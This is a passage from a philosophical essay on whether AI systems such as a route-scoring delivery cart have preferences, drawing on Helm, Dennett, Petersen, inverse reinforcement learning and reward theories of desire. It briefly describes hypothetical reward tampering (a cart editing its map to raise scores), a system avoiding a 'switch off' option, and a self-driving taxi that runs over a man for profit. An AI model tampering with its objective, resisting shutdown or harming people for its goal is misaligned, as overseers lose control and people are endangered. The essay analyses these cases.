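Dispositionalists can accept this as useful engineering but ask why it should determine whether the cart has preferences. Suppose two trained carts respond equally well to floods, new routes and changes in the number of parcels, but engineers find a pattern that represents value in only one of them. It would be strange to conclude that the other has no preferences, especially since the engineers may have missed a more complicated pattern. The representationalist can reasonably leave the question open until someone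 understands the second cart's network, but then we could know everything a system would do and still not know whether it prefers anything.

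## The view that preferring requires something to matter to the system

A dog that wants to go out and a chess computer that plays to win both pursue goals, but the philosopher Bennett Helm thinks that only the dog has a desire. According to Vierkant's review of Helm's book *Emotional Reason*, the dog values the fresh air, whereas the computer pursues its goals rationally without caring about them. If preference also requires caring, the scoring cart doesn't prefer route B. It gives B the highest score and avoids B in a flood, but it doesn't matter to the cart whether any parcels arrive.

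### Why Helm thinks goals are not enough

In *The Significance of Emotions*, Helm (1994) calls what the chess computer lacks "robust desire", which involves seeing something in favour of an action because of its significance to oneself. In *Emotions and Motivation*, Helm defends this account against the Humean view, by which the chess computer does want to win. Humeans separate belief from desire much as Millikan separates an inventory from a shopping list. When a belief doesn't match the world, you should correct the belief, and when a desire doesn't, you should change the world.

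Helm objects that Humeans can criticize a desire only by reference to other desires. They can say that wanting a third helping of chocolate cake conflicts with wanting to lose weight, but they have to take the remaining desires for granted. According to Helm, people and animals pursue goals because they find them worth pursuing, and we judge a desire by whether its object really is worth pursuing. A Humean can answer that we want some things for no further reason. Helm admits to sidestepping a large debate about where practical reasons come from, so this step in the argument depends mostly on how wanting seems to us when we want something.

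Helm calls mattering "import". If something has import for you, it is worthy of your attention and action. You can't care about having a clean house if you rarely notice dirt, or if you notice it and never feel moved to clean. You may sometimes be distracted, but you generally have to be vigilant and prepared to act.

Helm thinks that emotions provide most of this vigilance. Suppose you are angry at your children for tracking mud into the house. The children are the target of your anger. Its focus is having a clean house, which is the thing you care about that makes the anger understandable. If the anger is genuine, you should also worry about cleaning up before your guests arrive, and feel relieved if you can and embarrassed if you can't. It would be strange to be upset if the children tidied up without being asked. These emotions form a pattern that carries over to new situations. The pattern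 is also rational, in that it would be a mistake to be angry about the mud but feel nothing when it is gone.

On this account, for something to have import is for it to be the focus of such a pattern of emotions and desires. So no creature could have fear as its only emotion, because fear makes no sense without relief, disappointment and hope.

This looks circular, since emotions are supposed both to respond to what matters and to make it matter. Helm replies that neither comes first and that the two arise together. Speakers give a word its meaning by how they use it, yet one speaker can still misuse it. Similarly, your overall pattern of emotions can settle what matters to you even when a single burst of anger is misplaced.

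### What the pattern would require of a cart

Suppose the scoring cart takes route B with eight parcels, but a fallen tree blocks the road and none arrive. When the next menu of routes comes in, the cart computes the scores from the same map and takes B again. An engineer could make it add a minute to B's time after every failure, which would help it adapt. But for deliveries to matter to the cart, one failure would have to change what it attends to and how it responds to later events.

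| Event | Emotion in a person | What the cart would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain is forecast on B | Fear | Check the water level often and prepare another route |
| The rain passes | Relief | Stop checking and turn to other things |
| A driver parks across the road | Anger | Try to get the van moved and watch for that driver later |
| The parcels don't arrive | Disappointment | Look for what went wrong and start the next trip differently |

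Four separate rules could produce everything in the last column, but Helm's account also requires the responses to share a focus. We could test for this by cancelling the order. If the responses share a focus, the checking, the dispute with the driver and the search for what went wrong should all stop together because the delivery is no longer worth protecting, whereas someone would have to switch off four separate rules one by one. We could also add a customer and see whether all four responses extend to the new deliveries without further programming.

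Simple animals show a small part of this pattern. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, describes experiments in which a stimulus imitating an approaching predator passed over fruit flies. The more often it passed, the more the flies moved and hopped, and they calmed down gradually, over tens of seconds. The number of passes also affected whether starved flies stayed at a patch of food or returned to it. One kind of event therefore changed several later responses, but this is far from the full pattern, which includes relief and disappointment.

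Nothing in the table seems impossible to build, so one reply to Helm is that an engineer could give a machine import. Helm's argument doesn't clearly rule this out. Helm contrasts us with chess computers, which lack emotions, and in the 1994 paper explains desire by patterns of rationality that the subject must display in its behaviour. If displaying these patterns is enough, a cart that displayed them would qualify. But so would a large enough lookup table, which brings back Block's objection to defining the mind by behaviour.

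Vierkant's objection is different. Helm wants emotions to be answerable to something beyond themselves, but Vierkant argues that Helm's only standard for a correct emotion is whether it coheres with the person's other emotions and judgements. If coherence is enough, the engineer's job looks easier, because building a sufficiently coherent pattern would provide everything that mattering involves.

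A defender can point out that Helm calls emotions *feelings* of import, and that the cart would only act as if it had them. But then the defender can no longer use the pattern to distinguish the dog from the cart, and has to explain what feeling adds.

### Systems that keep themselves going

Another explanation of why winning doesn't matter to the chess computer is that its continued existence doesn't depend on winning. A bacterium must constantly take in energy and rebuild itself or it will fall apart, so sugar is good for it in a way that winning isn't good for a computer. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system that continually produces its own parts "autopoietic". Enactivists, who explain minds by the activity of living bodies, built on this idea.

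Ezequiel Di Paolo saw that staying alive is all or nothing, so by itself it can explain why a condition is fatal but not why one survivable condition is worse than another. He therefore added that the organism must detect when it is heading towards breakdown and act to prevent it. This makes his account more relevant to preference, which requires some conditions to be better or worse than others.

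The anthropologist Terrence Deacon makes a related case against computers. *Machines versus Organisms* (2022) quotes him calling computation an idealization that treats the physical details of energy use as irrelevant. *Has Dennett undercut his own position* (2015) summarizes his view: artifacts built on that idealization are "parasitical" because they depend on a user for energy, upkeep, interpretation and their reason for existing. Dennett discussed this view in a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they*. A chess program gets its energy from the wall socket, and AI researchers assumed they could deal with energy and self-repair later. Deacon thinks a design that leaves these out will be the wrong kind.

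Suppose the depot gives the scoring cart one unit of battery charge for each point it scores, and the cart stops when the charge runs out. Enactivists could still deny that the cart has a stake in choosing B, because a cart with a flat battery sits in the road undamaged until someone charges it, whereas a starved bacterium decays. The cart also chooses by the same formula whether its battery is full or nearly empty, so its need for charge doesn't affect its choice. Enactivists would find it harder to dismiss a cart that repaired its own parts and whose choices depended on its charge.

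Dennett moved some way towards this view, though he had done more than anyone to defend ascribing desires to machines when that is the easiest way to predict them. In 1978 he had described the mind as a committee of simpler and simpler agents, ending with ones that only pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. The scoring cart does the same when it compares two routes. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought this account basically right but regretted the words "committee" and "machine". A computer's circuits all get the power they need however well they do their jobs, but he now believed that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that those that become useful in networks do best. He suggested that people doubt a computer could care about anything because its parts face no risks, "so it doesn't have to care", and not because it is made of silicon.

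In the 2013 talk, Dennett supported this with an experiment on monkeys. Experimenters sewed two of a monkey's fingers together for a few weeks, and the area of the brain that represented them shrank. Neurons that had served those fingers took on other work. He explained this by saying that neurons look for work because they die without it. The experiment is some evidence that neurons compete, but much weaker evidence that a monkey cares about things *because* its neurons compete. One reader of the published transcript also asked why programmers couldn't put the competition into software, which Dennett doesn't clearly answer in the talk.

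According to *Dennett recants* (2017), a blog post on Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett came to accept that the metabolism and life cycle of neurons affect how they work. He still thought that a computer could be conscious if it simulated a whole brain, including every quirk of every neuron. The post objects that simulations always leave something out, and a reader replied that explanations do too. The reader has a point, because an omission matters only if the missing part contributes to consciousness, and nobody has shown which parts do.

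### Goals made of smaller goals

The philosopher Steve Petersen turned Dennett's suggestion into a theory in a 2025 talk, *Desire homuncularism*. ("Homunculi" are the little agents that some theories place inside the mind.) The theory holds that a system can really care about something only if its parts have simpler cares of their own. This series of simpler and simpler parts ends with processes, described by Deacon, that exist only while energy flows through them and that help each other last longer.

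Petersen compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation still aims at profit after it replaces an employee, but a club's aims shift when members join or leave, because they come from what the members want, specifically from the plans that can't be made better for one member without becoming worse for another. The scoring cart is like the corporation, since replacing its motor wouldn't change its formula.

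His other argument is that goals made this way are harder to satisfy by cheating. An accountant can satisfy a corporation's profit motive by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, and a scoring cart that could edit its own map could raise B's score from 4 to 8 by recording that the trip takes no time. But someone trying to fool a club would have to fool every member. Petersen thinks AlphaGo, and perhaps today's language models, have detailed models of the world but goals as thin as a thermostat's.

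This may explain why some goals are firmly tied to the world, but it doesn't show that a system without such goals has no preferences. A person whose only aim is to be rich can be fooled by a false bank statement and still prefers more money to less. It is also unclear why caring should begin with two processes that prolong each other, when neither seems to care about anything on its own. The theory may also be too broad, since it seems to imply that a well-integrated club itself cares about things. Petersen leaves open whether clubs or nations would then have moral status.

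Proponents of these views disagree about whether machines could meet the requirement. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that mainstream AI systems cannot truly care because they are "in an obvious sense not alive". Petersen finds some truth in that intuition but defines the requirement by how a system works, so a non-biological system could meet it.

Butlin argues against the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests needed for experiences that feel good or bad. Animals have such experiences about external events, including events connected with reproduction. A non-living system could copy the internal processes behind those experiences. Conscious experiences depend on what happens inside a system, so it shouldn't matter that the copy isn't alive.

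The reply also works fairly well for wants. A parent may risk death for a child, and people want clean houses and finished novels, none of which keeps their cells supplied with energy. Helm makes a similar complaint about the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who ties emotions to the smooth running of the body. Helm objects that we can't always explain in biological terms what we find worthwhile. A defender of self-maintenance can answer that metabolism is an internal process, and that a copy without it would leave out part of what produces the want. The defender would then need evidence that metabolism shapes the want for a clean house, beyond keeping the person alive to have it.

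### Whether mattering requires consciousness

Some philosophers think things matter only to a being that can feel. Mogensen examines this claim by distinguishing two kinds of desire. You have a behavioural desire for something if you are motivated to bring it about, for whatever reason. You have an attitudinal desire if the prospect also pleases or attracts you. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush agreed to Democratic leaders' demands in order to reduce the deficit, but said he hadn't wanted to. He had a behavioural desire to agree but not an attitudinal one.

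The philosopher Eden Lin holds that attitudinal desire is partly a conscious feeling. Mogensen thinks instead that it involves a positive emotion or similar state, or a disposition to have one, and that such states may occur without consciousness. Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice. The faces changed how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank, but not how people said they felt. Critics reply that the faces may have caused conscious feelings too faint or brief to report. Even if they didn't, the experiment concerns slight reactions in people who are otherwise conscious, so it is weak evidence about a system that is never conscious.

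Mogensen also discusses a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan. A scientist on another planet captures a small robot, which protests, and its mother begs for its life. These robots make art and form families but have no conscious experience. Kagan finds it obviously wrong to cut the robot open, and thinks this is because it is an agent with preferences. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but thinks the robots' emotions explain why, since corporations may also be agents in Kagan's sense and few people mind breaking one up. He doesn't give the case much weight, because it is hard to imagine strong emotions while also imagining that nobody feels them.

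These conditions are hard to meet. Many theories hold that emotions involve monitoring the state of one's own body, and systems like ChatGPT don't have bodies. A cart has a body, but monitoring its battery level doesn't amount to having an emotion. Mogensen allows that these theories may describe only how emotions work in animals.

But the restrictions concern which desires make someone's life go better when satisfied. Mogensen relies on the view, which he takes to be mainstream, that desires as such don't have to be conscious, and he says the behavioural sense is arguably the standard one in analytic philosophy. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare*, Veit insists that only things that can feel can have welfare, but grants for the sake of argument that non-conscious AI systems could have preferences. A scoring cart could therefore prefer B even if it failed every test of welfare in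 this debate.

### Preferring and caring

People seem to have many preferences among things they hardly care about. Nora may take a blue pen instead of a black one and feel nothing if someone else gets the blue one first. Someone who holds this view could say that her preference comes with a tiny disappointment, which is plausible for a choice of tea but less so for a choice of pen. Or they could apply the requirement to the whole person, so that Nora can have idle preferences because other things matter to her. But it would then be puzzling why a preference that involves no emotion should depend on unrelated emotions.

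Helm says little about preference here, mentioning in a footnote that preferences and priorities give structure to what has import and then setting the matter aside. This suggests that preferring means ranking things that already matter, in which case the cart has nothing to rank. The phrase "robust desire" in the earlier paper may leave room for a weaker kind, but in the later one Helm denies that a chess computer's goals are genuine desires, because only import makes a goal worth pursuing from the subject's point of view. This is a good argument that the cart has no reason of its own to take B. It is less obviously an argument that the cart doesn't prefer B, unless every preference must give its owner a reason.

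Someone might leave the last slice of pizza out of politeness, though it looks delicious. If preferring meant looking forward to something, this person would prefer to eat the slice. On Hausman's account, the person prefers to leave it, because a preference reflects everything that counts for or against an option. Helm's version of the view can give the same result, because someone who would be embarrassed to take the slice cares about manners as well as pizza.

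The philosopher David Chalmers's Vulcans are a harder case for Helm. They are conscious and have serious intellectual and moral goals, but they feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. Suppose one of them also has no emotions at all and spends its life on mathematics instead of music. It seems to prefer mathematics. Mogensen can accept this, and denies only that satisfying such desires would benefit the Vulcan. Helm allows that judging something worthwhile can move people to act just as emotions do. But he thinks that unless someone's judgements and emotions broadly agree, there is no clear fact about what matters to them. It would follow that there is no clear fact about whether mathematics matters to the Vulcan, even after decades of work on it.

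Dennett and Petersen write mostly about caring, and their views are easier to accept as accounts of caring than of preferring. Petersen thinks the difference matters in practice, because a system indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool that people can safely switch off, while one that cares is more likely to resist being switched off. But a system can resist without caring. If the depot adds "switch off" to the scoring cart's menu, with no parcels and no minutes, that option scores 0, and the cart will take A, B or C instead whenever one of them scores above 0.

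## How many objectives fit the same choices

The maker of the carts wrote the delivery score and so knows that the carts choose routes by it. Someone who only watches the carts has to infer an objective from their choices, and many objectives fit. Any numbers that rank the routes in the order B, C, A fit those choices, including the squares of the scores.

Choices among lotteries narrow down which objectives fit. Suppose the scoring cart can choose either route C or a coin flip between routes A and B, and it picks the option with the higher average score.

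| Numbers the cart averages | Route C | Coin flip between A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Squares of the scores | 9 | 10 | Coin flip |
| Square roots of the scores | 1.73 | 1.71 | Route C |

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices among lotteries, if they satisfy a few axioms, determine a utility function U except for its zero point and unit. An observer can replace U with aU + b, where a is positive, but can't make any other change.

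This helps only with systems that choose among lotteries. The table cart has no entries for coin flips, so nothing it does could show whether B beats C by a little or a lot. The numbers an observer works out may also differ from the ones a system stores. A cart could store the delivery scores but average their square roots whenever it faced a lottery, and its choices would look like those of a cart that stored the square roots.

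Mistakes can also help identify an objective. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. In one of its models, someone compares two runs of a system and is more likely to pick the worse one when the two are close in value. The error rate then shows how far apart the runs are, whereas perfect comparisons show only their order. If a cart chose this way and took B over C 73% of the time and B over A 88% of the time, an observer could recover the gaps between the scores. But this depends heavily on the errors following the exact pattern the model assumes.

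An objective can also fit because it rules nothing out. If all three routes score 7, every route is an argmax, and a cart maximizes the score whatever it does. A lecture by Martin makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a constant reward for all states explains any policy. (If some runs have more steps than others, a constant penalty per step favours short runs, but a reward of zero still fits everything.)

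In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to infer rewards from behaviour and used "degeneracy" to describe the large number of rewards that fit the same behaviour. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This excludes constant rewards, but the chosen reward may not predict other choices. Suppose we have seen only that a cart takes B from the full menu, and we limit rewards to between 0 and 1. The sharpest separation gives B a 1 and the other routes 0, which doesn't help us predict what the cart will take from {A, C}.

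### Rewards spread over several steps

More objectives fit the same choices when a choice takes several steps. Suppose a cart can drive straight from start to end for a reward of 3, or stop at a depot on the way. The reward is 2 for reaching the depot and 4 for going from there to the end, so the route through the depot is better, with a total of 6.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a way to change the reward for each step without changing which policy is best. An engineer gives every state a number, called its potential. Each step then pays its old reward, plus the potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

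R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the cart goes from state s to state s′ by action a, Φ is the potential, and γ discounts later rewards. With no discounting, γ is 1. If the depot has a potential of 5 and the start and end have 0, the rewards change as follows:

| Step | Old reward | Change in potential | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to depot | 2 | +5 | 7 |
| Depot to end | 4 | −5 | −1 |
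| Start to end | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The path through the depot still totals 6, and the direct path still totals 3. A cart loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering it, so only the potentials at the two ends of a path can affect its total.

Engineers use this method, called potential-based shaping, to give a learning system earlier hints about where to go. Other kinds of bonus can change which choices are best. Suppose a road leads back from the depot to the start, and taking it subtracts 3. Under the original rewards, each round trip loses 1, so going in circles lowers the cart's total. If the engineer adds 5 for reaching the depot but subtracts nothing for leaving it, each round trip gains 4, and the cart does best by never finishing its run. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes that preserve the best choices in every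 environment.

If we know the environment and see only the best behaviour in it, even more reward functions fit. The reward for the direct path could be 5 or −100 instead of 3, and a cart would still do best by going through the depot. Choices among lotteries over whole runs rule out these alternatives. But Skalse and colleagues proved that the reward function can still be rescaled, or shaped with a potential that has the same value at every starting state, without changing those choices. The choices also don't determine the rewards for steps that can never happen.

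Watching a system learn may not reveal its objective either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives extra shaping rewards, calculated from a potential function over states, with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with different estimates of the total reward each action will lead to. If those starting estimates come from the same potential function, both learners make the same updates throughout training, and they behave indistinguishably under a broad range of policies.

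We therefore can't tell from a cart's choices whether reaching the depot is worth 2 or 7, or whether leaving it is a reward or a penalty. This would matter if we wanted to know which moments of the journey are good by the cart's own standard, but not much if we only wanted to know whether the cart prefers one path to the other, since every shaped version ranks the two paths the same way.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

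All these results assume that the system is good at achieving its objective, but people are often bad at achieving theirs. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) therefore splits behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy has to guess both parts, and several very different pairs produce the carts' choices.

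| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take the route with the highest reward | The delivery score |
| Take the route with the lowest reward | Minus the delivery score |
| Follow the table cart's list and ignore rewards | Zero, or anything else |
| Take the route with the highest reward | 1 for the route on the list for that menu, 0 for the others |

Watching the system in more environments removes uncertainty about the reward if we know the planner is good, but it doesn't remove this problem, because a planner that reliably takes the worst action by its own reward will do so in every environment.

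Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. Any pair that fits the policy can be used to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A pair whose planner ignores the reward needs only the policy and a short instruction to follow it, so it is about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so the explanation that a person wants R and pursues it sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that they want the opposite and always get it wrong.

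Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most of us would accept for a human is considerably more complex than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include how much of each price was bias, which can't be determined from the policy alone. This part of the argument is less secure, as they acknowledge, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the intended pair is the shortest.

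The conjecture doesn't apply to the scoring cart. With many routes, "take the highest delivery score" is probably close to the shortest description of what the cart does, so simplicity wouldn't count against the intended pair, but it wouldn't favour that pair over its mirror image either.

I doubt that the mirror image is a serious rival explanation of the cart's choices. Many route planners store costs and choose the route with the lowest, and nobody concludes that they want high-cost routes. We call the numbers costs because the planner avoids high ones. To say that a cart wants low delivery scores but always picks high ones, we would need evidence of what it wants other than its choices. We sometimes have such evidence with people. A man who goes back to gambling every night and regrets it every morning gives us a reason to think that his choices work against something he wants.

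The difference between R and its opposite matters to anyone who wants to help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares preferences with two theories of gravity that make exactly the same predictions. Physicists could use either theory, and it wouldn't matter which was right, but a helper who guesses that the gambler wants to gamble will act very differently from one who guesses that he wants to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result which implies that, without any assumption about the planner, whatever a helper does could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst possible policy.

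### Objectives over whole histories

So far the objectives have scored routes or steps. If an objective can score the full history together with the next action, every behaviour maximizes some objective. One such objective gives an action 1 if the system would take it after that history, and 0 otherwise. The system then always scores 1, which is the maximum.

Redescribing options weakened the consistency test, and the descriptions can also include when an option is chosen and what was chosen before it. For example, a cart that can take route A, B or C each day takes A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, then repeats the cycle. The cart has no fixed ranking of the routes, but it perfectly maximizes an objective that rewards taking B after A, C after B and A after C. Likewise, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes an objective that rewards each twitch at the moment it occurs.

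We can exclude some of these cases by restricting what the objective may depend on. Suppose the objective depends only on a cart's final location and remaining charge, and more charge is always better. A cart that spends charge driving from one depot to a second, then a third, and back to the first can't be maximizing this objective, because staying put would have left it in the same place with more charge. But this restriction also excludes ordinary preferences about how things happen, such as wanting to win without cheating.

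The AI researcher Rohin Shah used the construction to argue that a system can maximize expected utility without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but says we should call a system goal-directed only if modelling it as such makes the description needed to predict it shorter, much as Dennett does with patterns. The made-up objective for the twitching robot fails this test because writing it down requires describing everything the robot does.

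Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disputes Shah's conclusion. Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. That claim may help to predict what advanced systems will become, but it doesn't settle whether a particular cart has preferences now.

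### A unique best policy without a unique goal

Every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, so perhaps a system has a goal only if its behaviour is the single best way to achieve something. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) found that this stricter requirement excludes very little.

They consider any system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. An observer attributes to the system a goal and a belief about which environment it is in. That environment responds to the system's outputs and may also produce a success, which the system may not be able to detect. A policy is optimal for a given goal and environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. Every policy is optimal for at least one such pair, because all policies are optimal when success is impossible.

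The theorem is that a policy is uniquely optimal for some such pair if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. The "only if" half follows because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its probability of success is an average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it must do equally well, so the mixture isn't uniquely optimal.

For the other half, we can invent an environment in which any given deterministic policy is uniquely best. In the table cart's case, a judge has a copy of the cart's list and flips a coin each time the cart takes the listed route. The cart succeeds if any flip lands heads. The first time it takes another route, the judge stops flipping permanently. A cart that always follows its list is certain to succeed eventually, while one that first departs from it on the fourth trip gets only three flips, so its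 chance is 7/8. If every menu can turn up on every trip, any departure from the list lowers the overall chance of success, so following it is uniquely best.

All three carts are deterministic, and so is a reliable coin sorter. McGregor and colleagues describe their result as a kind of "no-go theorem", because someone might have hoped that agents would behave in some special way an observer could test for. They see it as a challenge for methods like Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. That comparison can partly meet the challenge because it weighs hypotheses against each other, and a sensible observer would start by giving the judge with the list a very low probability.

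The theorem doesn't identify the goal, because one policy can be uniquely optimal for many pairs of goals and beliefs. The table cart's policy is uniquely optimal for a cart that believes in the judge and wants heads, and also for a cart that believes the true travel times and wants a success whose probability rises with the delivery score. In the classical theorems about utility, the functions that fit are related by fairly simple transformations, but here the goals and beliefs can differ in kind. The two scoring carts that both ranked the routes C, B, A were a small example, since one had a wrong travel time and the other had a higher charge per minute.

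Limits on memory change the first half of the theorem. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. A driver who always turns off will take the first exit, and one who never turns off will miss the second. Turning off at each exit with a probability of one half succeeds a quarter of the time. No other policy does as well, so the unique best policy is random. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may help explain why some attributions of goals are more natural than others, which their theory doesn't yet explain.

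### Whether indeterminacy rules out preferences

Carts could still have preferences even though there is no single objective that they are maximizing. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about human beings, and if having preferences required that behaviour fit only one objective, people wouldn't have any either.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about people. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language from what its speakers do and say. Quine argued that the linguist could write incompatible translation manuals that fitted all the speakers' dispositions equally well, and that no further fact would make one of them right. He thought the same about attributing beliefs and desires, and concluded that talk of them is indispensable in everyday life but has no place in a strict account of reality.

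Donald Davidson accepted the indeterminacy but not that conclusion. He compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without casting doubt on whether it is warm outside. The comparison works very well for choices among lotteries, where only the zero point and the unit can vary, and nearly as well for shaping. In both cases we can say the preference is whatever all the fitting objectives share. For the carts' ordinary choices, that is the ordering B, C, A.

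People who identify preference with consistent choice should accept this, since they claim only an ordering. Skalse and colleagues similarly point out that ambiguity does no practical harm if every reward that fits the choices leads to the same result in the intended use. But not every objective that fits the cart's choices gives the same ordering. A constant objective ranks all the routes equally, and the reversed objective ranks them backwards. To keep the ordering, we have to assume that the cart's choices show what it ranks higher, which revealed preference theorists build into the definition of preference.

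Dennett can discard the judge with the list, because it doesn't make the cart easier to predict. He can also treat a maximizer of R and a minimizer of −R as one hypothesis in two notations. MacDermott and colleagues' measure does the same, since it scores R and −R alike. They aim to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, whereas Ng and Russell ask which goal it pursues. The answer to one question can therefore be fairly unambiguous even when the answer to the other is highly ambiguous.

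Tests in changed circumstances rule out some objectives. A cart that wants about seven parcels takes B in a flood, and one that wants a high delivery score doesn't. But these tests can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, or detect a planner that consistently works against its own reward. These limits are the best argument for looking inside the system. If an engineer finds the formula in the scoring cart, and changing the charge per minute changes the cart's choices as expected, the judge with the list no longer explains well how that cart works.

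Internal evidence can also reveal differences that seem irrelevant to preference. One cart might store 2 and 4 for the steps through the depot, and another 7 and −1. Both pairs total 6, and it would be odd to say that the carts prefer different paths just because the individual numbers differ. On Helm's view, even finding a single objective wouldn't establish a preference, because the cart might still not care about that objective. A pattern of relief and disappointment would be useful evidence of what someone wants, though, particularly when their choices seem to work against what they want.

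Davidson excluded bizarre interpretations with the principle of charity, which says that we should interpret people as mostly rational and mostly right about the world. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise conclude that people must share some assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, since we often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that we can't get them from observation alone. Davidson also thought that being interpretable in this charitable way is part of having beliefs and desires at all. But we can interpret a coin sorter charitably too, as wanting every coin in the right slot and knowing how to get it there. We can use charity to choose among objectives for something that has preferences, but not to determine whether the coin sorter has any.

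## Whether reward used in training becomes the system's own objective

Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that reinforcement learning can adapt a system to a reward function without making that function the system's goal. The trained cart received the delivery score as its reward on every training run, but this does not establish that the cart wants high delivery scores.

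### One learning step

Many reinforcement-learning systems keep an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action and correct it as they go. After each step, the system computes a temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward for the step, and Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action the system just took in state s. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the state it reached, and γ is the discount, as before. If the error is positive, the step went better than estimated, so the system raises the estimate. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, compares this to weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, a forecaster can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday.

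Take the cart that can drive straight from start to end for a reward of 3, or get 2 for reaching a depot and another 4 for going on to the end. Suppose that all its estimates start at zero, later rewards count in full, and each correction moves an estimate by half the error. If the cart goes through the depot on its first three trips, the estimates change as follows:

| Trip | Error on reaching the depot | New estimate for that step | Error on reaching the end | New estimate for that step |
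|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 | 1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 2.5 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 3.75 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3.5 |

The step to the depot gives a reward of only 2, less than the 3 for driving straight to the end. But by the third trip, the estimate for the depot step has risen above 3, because the corrections have added some of the later reward to it. After many more trips, the two estimates approach 6 and 4, and the errors approach zero.

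If engineers then switch off the learning, the estimates stay fixed. The cart can keep choosing the depot by comparing 6 with 3, even though it never receives another reward. Policy-gradient methods instead use reward to make actions more or less likely, so the finished policy may not contain any estimates of reward.

### Wanting something by learning from it

Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. Like the woman with a stutter, he has the disposition without the desire. Timothy Schroeder, who later worked with Nomy Arpaly, avoided such cases by defining desires in terms of learning. On Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, quoted in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024), to want P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward". A reward here is anything that triggers reinforcement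 learning.

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) explains the theory with an example of two dancers. Ella steps forward, Louis steps back, and Ella smiles. Seeing her smile makes Louis's brain more likely to release a learning signal, which strengthens the connection between seeing her step forward and stepping back himself. On this theory, Louis's desire for people to smile at him is the fact that his brain is set up to learn from smiles in this way.

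The desire is the setup that produces the learning signal, not the signal itself. A smile that Louis fully expects produces no signal, just as the cart's errors shrink towards zero, but he still wants smiles, even while he is asleep. Pober compares such a state to a light bulb that stays connected to its switch while the light is off. To get preferences from this theory, we can say that a system prefers X to Y if representing X contributes more to the learning signal than representing Y does.

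Altehenger and colleagues argue that AI systems can have desires of this kind. One of their examples is a self-driving taxi called Tesber, which learns from making a profit. One night a man is lying in the road, nobody is watching, and Tesber runs him over because stopping would take time. They argue that Tesber wants profit, has no desire to do what is right, and so deserves a certain kind of blame.

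Another example is a computer game character that learns from the player's feedback. Its designers want it to maximize the player's enjoyment, but Altehenger and colleagues conclude that it wants positive feedback, because its learning responds to that. Positive feedback arrives when the player is pleased, when the player presses a key, and when a number in the computer's memory goes up. On this theory, the system wants whichever of these it represents when it learns. But many artificial learners receive reward only as a number and don't represent where it came from. If the number doesn't represent anything to the system, it is doubtful that the system wants anything on this theory, however well it learns.

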